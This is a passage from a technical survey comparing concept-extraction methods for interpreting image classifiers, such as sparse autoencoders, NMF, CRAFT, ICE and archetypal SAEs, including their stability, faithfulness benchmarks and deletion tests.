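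Ordinary NMF has no such preference. With as many concepts as channels, it could return the channels themselves, which reproduce the activations perfectly but explain nothing new. ICE and CRAFT avoid this by using a few dozen concepts at most. SAEs often use thousands, more than the layer has channels, because a network may represent more features than it has channels by using overlapping directions. A single channel can then respond to several unrelated things.

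Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, explain that k-means, PCA, NMF and SAEs solve the same reconstruction problem under different constraints. SAEs differ mainly in scale. They train on small batches, so one dictionary can cover a whole dataset. The researchers used all 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, this gave more than 60 million activation vectors, which the SAE went through 50 times during training.

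With a single dictionary, classes can share a concept like "wheel", whereas CRAFT would find it separately for each class. SAEs also accept negative activations, which NMF doesn't. ICE's method for calculating each concept's contribution to the logit still works if only global average pooling and a linear layer follow the layer being analyzed.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Fel and colleagues found that SAEs can produce quite different concepts when retrained on the same data from a different random start. They found the best pairing of directions between two runs and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. On DINOv2, a transformer, the average was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.93 for a variant of NMF that allows negative activations.

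Their solution, the archetypal SAE, requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, it uses averages of 32,000 k-means centres, and a relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages. On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the similarity to 0.93 and reconstructed the activations almost as well as TopK.

They also tested two convolutional networks. For each class, they found the dictionary direction most similar to the class's output weights, then averaged these similarities over all classes. The table gives results for the smallest and largest dictionaries, with about 500 and 32,000 concepts.

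| SAE | ConvNeXt, smallest | ConvNeXt, largest | ResNet50, smallest | ResNet50, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Archetypal | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Fel and colleagues interpret a higher score as better recovery of the directions the classifier uses, but a good concept doesn't have to align with a class's weights. For example, a wheel concept can support both "car" and "bus" without matching the weights of either. Archetypal directions may also score well just because they resemble class averages. Boubekki and Clemmensen found a similarity of about 0.5 between output weights and a class's activations on a different ResNet, not far below the archetypal scores for ResNet50.

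Another test used collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20. For each object, the researchers looked for the concept that best indicated its presence. On ResNet50, the accuracy was 81.5% for TopK, 83.3% for the NMF variant and 96.3% for the archetypal SAE. If each object appears equally often, always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. So the first two methods may have been only slightly better than that, while the archetypal SAE clearly found most of the objects. The dictionaries had exactly one concept per object, so the result doesn't show how well large dictionaries work.

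### Aircraft parts and image similarity

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a small ConvNeXt that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The last feature maps had 768 channels and 49 positions per image, and the dictionary had 8,192 concepts. The SAE reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations.

Several concepts corresponded mainly to parts such as landing gear, cockpits or the struts between a biplane's wings, but many were less clear on closer inspection. For example, one responded mostly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on the Boeing 737, so it may represent that aircraft family as much as the part.

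Sharma's penalty on concept strengths was weak. It averages over 8,192 concepts, while the reconstruction error averages over 768 channels. In the formula above, this penalty corresponds to a $\lambda$ of only about 0.0009. The near-perfect reconstruction may therefore depend on using many concepts at once, which would make the explanation harder to read.

To test whether concepts affect the prediction, Sharma set a concept's strength to zero, decoded the result and ran the rest of the network. Sharma included reconstructions with nothing removed in the comparison, so that the SAE's own errors wouldn't count as effects of the concept. Sharma concludes that some concepts are relevant to the class, but that the evidence for a prediction is often spread over several concepts and positions. The test covered eight easily interpreted concepts, each on the 50 positions where it was strongest, so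 it can't establish how many of the 8,192 concepts are useful.

Removing a concept inside the network may also be less disruptive than blanking out pixels, which is what ABC's deletion test does. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) compared the two on collages of four small pictures. They either covered one picture or subtracted its SAE concept from the image's activations, then measured how far the resulting activations were from ordinary ones. On ResNet50, the distance was 0.86 after subtraction and between 1.26 and 2.08 after covering. On ConvNeXt, it was 0.92 after subtraction and between 1.08 and 1.26 after covering. The ranking was the same on four transformers.

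A small distance does not show that subtraction had an effect, because removing nothing would also leave the activations looking normal. Roberts and colleagues therefore tested removing concepts shared by two images, and the similarity of the images fell in 86% to 95% of cases.

### Human annotations and dictionary size: transformer results

The most direct 2026 tests of whether SAE concepts match human ones used only transformers. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 concepts on image representations from CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the concepts with human labels for bird attributes and for objects in everyday scenes. Up to three SAE concepts could jointly represent one label, because an SAE may split "striped belly" into "stripes" and "belly".

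The researchers tested whether matched concepts represent the features themselves and not their usual surroundings. They used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as giving a bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street, and checked whether the matched concepts switched on or off as expected.

For CLIP, bigger dictionaries often did worse on this test. With TopK on the bird pictures, agreement with the labels improved up to 2,048 concepts, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four SAE designs responded less well to edits at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionaries. However, the limit of three concepts per label puts large dictionaries at a disadvantage if they split a feature into many finer ones. The labels also may not cover those finer features.

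Standard quality measures can't replace such tests. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a score from research on language models. A language model reads captions of image regions together with a concept's strengths and writes a description of the concept. A language model then predicts the concept's strengths in other images from that description, and more accurate predictions give a higher score. A user study supported using the score to measure interpretability. On three transformers, common measures such as reconstruction accuracy and sparsity correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Sharma's accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that people would understand the concepts.

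A dictionary also doesn't show how its concepts are related. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) trained one SAE on image regions and another on whole images, then learned which local concepts predict each global one. On a CLIP transformer, they compared the learned links with a list of 11 broad categories and their parts, such as birds and wings. The learned links had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.893, compared with 0.714 for links based on how often concepts occurred together.

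### Concepts with holes in them

SAEs that work on image regions usually process each position separately, so shuffling the positions of a photograph's activations would not change the training loss. The loss therefore does not favor a concept that covers a whole lawn over several that each cover scattered pieces of it.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can split objects and leave holes in their concept maps. The paper's Spatial-SAE predicts part of each position's description from neighbouring positions and uses a second set of concepts for local details. The loss encourages neighbouring positions to agree on the shared part.

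On synthetic data with known concepts, this improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2 with TopK, a score for how well concepts matched labelled regions rose from 57.5 to 65.4. The activations were harder to reconstruct, mainly in fine detail. A language model, not people, judged whether the new concepts were easier to interpret.

The shuffling argument also applies to ICE, ECLAD and NAVE, because NMF and k-means treat each position as a separate row of data. Mencattini and colleagues didn't test convolutional networks, where neighbouring positions have overlapping receptive fields and so tend to have similar activations. This similarity may reduce the fragmentation without any change to the loss.

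## How the methods compare on the same tests

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against one or two others. A fair comparison requires a common description of the methods, which *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) provides for ACE, ICE and CRAFT. All three first extract concepts and then score their importance, and each step is a version of an older mathematical problem.

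### One factorisation, different constraints

Let $A$ be a matrix of activations with one row for each segment, crop or position. Extraction looks for two smaller matrices that reproduce it:

$$\min_{U,V}\ \|A-UV\|_F^2 .$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept's direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept a region contains. The techniques differ in what they allow $U$ and $V$ to be:

| Technique | Constraint | Consequence |
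|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of $U$ has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | One concept per region |
| PCA | The rows of $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1 | Amounts can be negative |
| NMF | $U$ and $V$ have no negative entries | Concepts can only add up |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes $U$ from $A$, with at most $K$ non-zero entries per row | A few concepts at a time, from a large dictionary |

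PCA captures variation, so it can miss a feature that every picture of a class contains, such as the head in pictures of dogs.

Fel and colleagues compared the first three techniques on the last layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
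| Share of zeros in $U$ (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Difference between concepts from different subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between the distributions of real and reconstructed activations (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from a reconstruction to the nearest real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

NMF reconstructed the activations almost as well as PCA, and its concepts were almost as stable as those from k-means. The pattern was similar on EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2. Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best compromise, but that depends on how much weight each measure gets, since k-means did at least as well as NMF on four of the five measures in the table. All three techniques left large errors.

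The equation starts from $A$, so it doesn't cover how a method chooses its regions or fits them to the network's input. The experiment therefore compares only the grouping steps of ACE, ICE and CRAFT.

### Importance as attribution

Saliency methods measure how the logit responds to changes in the pixels. Fel and colleagues point out that concept importance is calculated the same way, with the concept amounts in $U$ in place of the pixels. TCAV uses the gradient with respect to a concept's amount, and CRAFT uses Sobol indices. Fel and colleagues adapted seven more scores from saliency methods.

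If only a linear layer follows the concepts, most of these scores reduce to simple formulas. Let $u_i$ be the amount of concept $i$ in an image and $\omega_i$ its weight in the logit, so that its contribution is $u_i\omega_i$:

- The gradient is $\omega_i$, whatever the amount.
- Gradient times amount, Integrated Gradients and occlusion (removing one concept and recording the change) all rank concepts by $u_i\omega_i$.
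- RISE, which averages the logit over random weakenings of the other concepts, gives half of $u_i\omega_i$ plus a constant, so the ranking is the same.
- The total Sobol index is proportional to $(u_i\omega_i)^2$.

Fel and colleagues prove that the four scores in the second and third groups achieve the best possible results in c-deletion and c-insertion when the concepts come from this layer. An example with three concepts and a logit of 2 shows why the gradient and the Sobol index can do worse:

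| Concept | Weight | Amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | −3 | 1 | −3 |

| Ranking | Order of removal | Logit after each removal |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | B, A, C | −2, −3, 0 |
| Gradient | A, B, C | 1, −3, 0 |
| Sobol index | B, C, A | −2, 1, 0 |

The gradient ranks A first although the image contains little of it. The Sobol index ranks C second although C lowers the class logit. If no concept lowered the logit, the Sobol index would rank the concepts in the same order as their contributions.

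"Optimal" has a narrow meaning here. With a linear layer, removing a concept lowers the logit by that concept's contribution, so no other score can do better than one that ranks by contribution. The proof doesn't show that the concepts are recognisable or that they capture everything in the activations. It also doesn't apply to earlier layers, or to Visual-TCAV, which drops negative values.

Scores for single images also show differences within a class that a single ranking for the whole class would hide. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. In images where a pile of round yellow objects mattered most, the network was right only 40% of the time. The scores also help explain mistakes, such as a cathedral roof that the network labelled "lemon" because of its wedge shape.

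### The methods side by side

The table covers choices made both within and outside the factorisation. FACE isn't listed separately because it uses the same kind of crops as CRAFT and differs mainly in the factorisation.

| Method | Source of regions | Input to the network | Grouping | Importance score | Number of concepts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | People collect pictures | Whole pictures | None | Share of positive derivatives | Analyst's choice | Captions with a known role |
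| Visual-TCAV | People collect pictures | Whole pictures | None | Integrated Gradients, limited to the concept | Analyst's choice | Tags with a known role, deletion |
| ACE | SLIC on the photograph | Segments on grey, resized | K-means | TCAV | 25, then filtering | Odd one out, deletion of pixels |
| SPACE | Grid squares with high Grad-CAM values | Tiled squares | OPTICS | TCAV | Set by the clustering | Known defects |
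| ICE | Positions in feature maps | Whole photographs | NMF | Weight in the logit | User's choice | Reconstruction, matching |
| CRAFT | Square crops | Enlarged crops | NMF | Total Sobol index | User's choice | Predicting the network, deletion of concepts |
| HU-MCD | Segment Anything Model | Segments with layer masking | Subspace clustering | Contribution to the logit | Average number of segments | Matching, deletion by masking |
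| CoCoX | Feature maps with high Grad-CAM weights | Whole photographs | K-means | TCAV, then fault-lines | Silhouette score | Predicting the network |
| VRX | SLIC within the Grad-CAM region | Segments, as in ACE | K-means | Gradients in a surrogate network | Four per class in the examples | Repairing mistakes |
| ABC | SLIC on cluster maps | Rectangles at original size | NMF | Visual-TCAV | 7 to 20 by coherence, then merging | Matching, deletion of pixels |
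| ECLAD | Pixels, described at several layers | Whole images | K-means | Gradient times activation | User's choice | Letters with known masks |
| Sparse autoencoders | Positions in feature maps | Whole images | Learned dictionary | Varies | User's choice of dictionary size | Reconstruction, removal of concepts |

Any two methods in the table usually differ in several choices, so when one beats another, the result seldom shows which choice was responsible.

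### What deletion and insertion measure

The c-deletion score is the area under the curve of the logit as concepts are removed, so lower is better. For c-insertion, a higher area is better. A third test, C-μFidelity, removes random sets of concepts and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of the removed concepts' importance scores.

All three test how well a method ranks the concepts it has found. A method can rank these correctly and still miss a feature that accounts for half of the logit.

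The results also depend on where the removal happens. To remove a concept, ACE paints its pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible surroundings, HU-MCD hides them by layer masking, and CRAFT sets the concept's amount to zero inside the network. Setting the amount to zero avoids the misleading edges and shapes that blanked-out pixels create, so it is a cleaner test of a direction. But it tests only the part of the network after the chosen layer and can't show that the highlighted pixels contain the concept.

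Kumar and Ahuja distrust both versions. Setting activations to zero may not remove a concept completely, or may disturb others, and the altered activations may be unlike those of any real image. A non-linear network can behave unpredictably on such activations. The objection is serious for early layers. A linear last layer behaves predictably, but c-deletion there only adds up contributions that a researcher could calculate directly.

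### Reconstruction and stability

Reconstruction error measures how well the concepts preserve the activations. The tests of FACE showed that a low error does not guarantee accurate predictions. It also does not guarantee that people can recognise the concepts.

Stability is the average cosine similarity of the best-matched directions from two runs, and it depends on what changes between the runs. Fel, Boutin and colleagues changed the images, while Fel and colleagues changed the random seed in their 2025 work on archetypal SAEs. The 2025 work also found similar instability in ordinary SAEs when 5% or 10% of the data changed.

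Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, show that the greater stability of archetypal SAEs comes from their starting point, not from the constraint on their directions. Every archetypal SAE in the comparison began with the same k-means centres as its dictionary, so two runs were identical before training. The ordinary SAEs began with different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means start and trained it on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits:

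| SAE | Difference between runs | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The ordinary SAE with the k-means start was the most stable, so the archetypal constraint wasn't necessary for stability. When the researchers also gave archetypal SAEs random starts in a language model, two runs still differed by about 0.35 after training, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. The tests covered one class of images and one layer of a language model, but no convolutional network. They don't show whether the constraint has other benefits, such as the better recovery of objects in collages.

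Brzozowski and Chung distinguish between runs that agree because they share a starting point and runs that converge from different ones. Only convergence from different starting points is evidence that the data determine the concepts. Fixing the starting point helps an analyst who needs to reproduce an explanation, but getting the same result again is then little evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

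Cosine similarity can also make concepts look more stable than they are. If all activations share a large average, all directions point roughly the same way. The k-means centres for DINOv2 had an average similarity of 0.298 with one another, which fell to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation. This effect may also explain part of why PCA looks less stable than k-means and NMF. After ReLU, k-means centres and NMF directions have no negative entries, so even unrelated ones are fairly similar, whereas PCA directions can have negative entries, so their similarity isn't raised in this way.

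### When the concepts are unique

Two NMF runs can find different concepts even if both fit the data perfectly, so reconstruction error can't always be used to choose between them. For example, if three crops have the activations $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(3,3)$, NMF can reproduce them exactly with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, or with $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The first crop contains both concepts if the directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but only one if they are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$.

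In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) work out when the data determine the concepts uniquely. They treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and make one set of assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and another about how they combine into activations. If renumbering and rescaling are the only ways to redefine the concepts that satisfy both sets, the concepts are unique for practical purposes.

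For sparse dictionaries, the assumptions are that at most $s$ concepts are active at once, that activations are a weighted sum of the concepts' directions, and that any $2s$ directions are linearly independent. The third assumption prevents two different sets of $s$ concepts from producing the same activations. If they did, subtracting one description from the other would give a combination of up to $2s$ directions that equals zero, which linear independence rules out.

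The earlier SAE example had the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Any two are independent, but all three are not. The condition holds if only one concept is active at a time, and the activations then lie on three lines through zero that give the directions. If two can be active at once, the condition fails, because four directions in a plane can never be independent. The activations $(3,4)$ could then come from the third concept alone or from the first two together.

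Ordinary SAEs limit the number of active concepts but place no such condition on the directions, so their concepts are not guaranteed to be unique. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the dictionary after training. Even if the dictionary passes, the guarantee also requires the theory's other assumptions to hold. One is that every combination of $s$ concepts can occur, which is doubtful for photographs. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so a real training run may still end with different concepts.

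Independent component analysis has a similar guarantee if the concepts are statistically independent, at most one follows a normal distribution, and there are no more concepts than channels. Visual features often aren't independent. Wheels and roads, for example, tend to appear together. The paper's worked cases don't include NMF, so they offer no guarantee for ICE, CRAFT or ABC. Uniqueness also wouldn't guarantee that a concept is recognisable or relevant to a class.

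### Tests with people and known answers

A method could pass the odd-one-out (or intruder) test and the matching test by grouping similar-looking pictures, even if the groups have nothing to do with the classifier. The prediction test is harder to pass this way because its correct answers come from the network's behaviour. But its results depend heavily on the task. For example, CRAFT succeeded with huskies and wolves but failed with foxes.

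*CENDRe* (2026) compares concept methods for convolutional networks on synthetic time series, with masks showing where the patterns that define each class occur. A good method should find those patterns and rank them above irrelevant ones. As with ECLAD's letters, this test is valid only if the network relies on every pattern that the test's designers intended it to use.

### Doubts about post hoc concept maps

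*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) objects to post hoc methods in general because a network doesn't use the extracted concepts to make its prediction. Researchers therefore have to approximate each concept's importance and its location in the image, and both approximations may be wrong. For example, an enlarged heatmap is only a guess about which pixels activated a concept.

FaCT instead builds the concepts into the network. It uses B-cos networks, whose layers act as a weighted sum for a given input, and inserts a sparse autoencoder that all information must pass through. The concepts' contributions then add up to the logit, and the pixels' contributions add up to each concept's activation. On ImageNet, its accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of ordinary B-cos networks.

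Deleting concepts in order of FaCT's exact contributions lowered the logit faster than deleting them in order of gradients or Sobol indices, especially in early layers. This supports the criticism of approximate importance scores, but the test used FaCT's own networks, which are designed to make exact contributions available. In an ordinary network with a linear last layer, ICE can calculate exact contributions too. The criticism is therefore strongest for earlier layers and for the concept maps, which remain approximate at any layer with wide receptive fields.

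In the same experiment, removing just a few concepts at one early layer made accuracy collapse, because those concepts contributed to every decision. A steep fall in a deletion curve may therefore mean that the network needs a concept to work at all, rather than that the concept distinguishes one class from another. FaCT's scores still did better when Parchami-Araghi and colleagues protected those concepts from deletion.

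The C²-score is an automatic measure of coherence. It uses DINOv2 to describe the part of each image that a concept map highlights, averages the similarity of these descriptions, and subtracts the result for random maps. The score needs no labelled parts and can compare concepts of one class with concepts that many classes share. But DINOv2 is a different network from the classifier, so the score can't show whether the classifier treats the highlighted parts as the same concept.

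In one study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than single channels of a B-cos network. Adding the pixel maps to the example images helped mainly with concepts from early layers, such as curves. The study didn't include CRAFT or any other post hoc method.

### An independent benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja point out that each new concept method has come with its own new test of faithfulness. Their benchmark is more independent because they propose a measure and no competing method. It asks how well someone could predict the network's logits by multiplying the amount of each concept by its importance and adding up the results:

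$$\hat y_c=\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\,u_{c,k},$$

where $\alpha_{c,k}$ is the importance of concept $k$ for class $c$. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a person who reads an explanation has to do something like this sum in their head, so a more complicated formula would hide part of the work.

The first experiment checked the measure itself. It used the network's own output weights as a perfect explanation, then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and then the directions as well. The error in the class probabilities rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883. ICE's test, which checks reconstructed activations, still gave a perfect result with random importance scores because it doesn't use them. The test from ConceptShap trains an extra network to rebuild the activations, and by some measures random explanations scored better than perfect ones.

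Besides the ResNet-50 results for HU-MCD and MCD already mentioned, the main comparison covered five more methods and two more convolutional networks. CDISCO, which appears in the table, finds directions by singular value decomposition and scores them with gradients. "Same class" is the share of photographs for which the sum gave the same class as the network.

| Method | ResNet-50: error | ResNet-50: same class | VGG11: error | VGG11: same class | InceptionV3: error | InceptionV3: same class |
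|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.936 | 0.4% | 0.847 | 1.5% |
| ConceptShap | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.884 | 1.1% | 0.754 | 9.7% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.844 | 51.0% | 0.652 | 8.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.616 | 93.7% | 0.595 | 50.3% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.738 | 83.3% | 0.327 | 89.1% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.567 | 62.4% | 0.226 | 72.0% |

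The sparse autoencoder had the lowest error on all three networks, but other methods picked the right class more often on VGG11 and InceptionV3. The order of the other methods also varied by network, with MCD clearly beating ICE on two but losing to it on VGG11. A result from a single network is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but at least for CRAFT, the test is a poor fit. It uses Sobol indices as weights in the logit, when they are shares of variance. In the earlier example with contributions of 4 and 0.75, the indices were 0.966 and 0.034 and the amounts were 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each index by its amount and adding the results gives 0.98, although the logit was 4.75. If all predicted logits are too small, the probabilities come out nearly equal for all 101 classes, and the error is large even when the right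 class has the highest logit. This fits CRAFT's result on ResNet-50, where its error was about the same as that of a random explanation but it picked the right class 90.6% of the time.

The same mismatch probably explains why CRAFT did worse than guessing on a MobileNetV2 that predicts whether celebrities' portraits have certain attributes. CRAFT was right only 19.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Sobol indices and NMF amounts are never negative, so their weighted sum can't be negative and will tend to predict that every attribute is present. Using ICE's exact weights with CRAFT's concepts would show how much of the error comes from the concepts.

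The autoencoder also has an advantage because it learns one dictionary from all classes, so the benchmark never has to apply one class's concepts to photographs of another. When given more concepts, ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO and ConceptShap barely improved or got worse on at least one measure, unlike MCD and HU-MCD.

The benchmark covers only the last layer, doesn't test whether people understand the concepts, and leaves out ACE. Bhusal and colleagues compared ACE with ICE and CRAFT, and so did *TraNCE* (2025), but both comparisons come from the developers of a competing method. *TraNCE* reports that its method did marginally better than the other three on its own faithfulness score.

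None of these three comparisons includes a method that selects patches where the network responds, as SPACE, CoCoX and VRX do using Grad-CAM and ABC does using activations. The evidence that such patches are better than segments or crops still comes from the methods' own developers. Kumar and Ahuja's measure wouldn't suit ABC without changes, because Visual-TCAV's attributions overlap and don't add up to the logit. A fairer test would use the design of Fel, Boutin and colleagues but vary only the source of the regions, keeping the factorisation and the importance score fixed.
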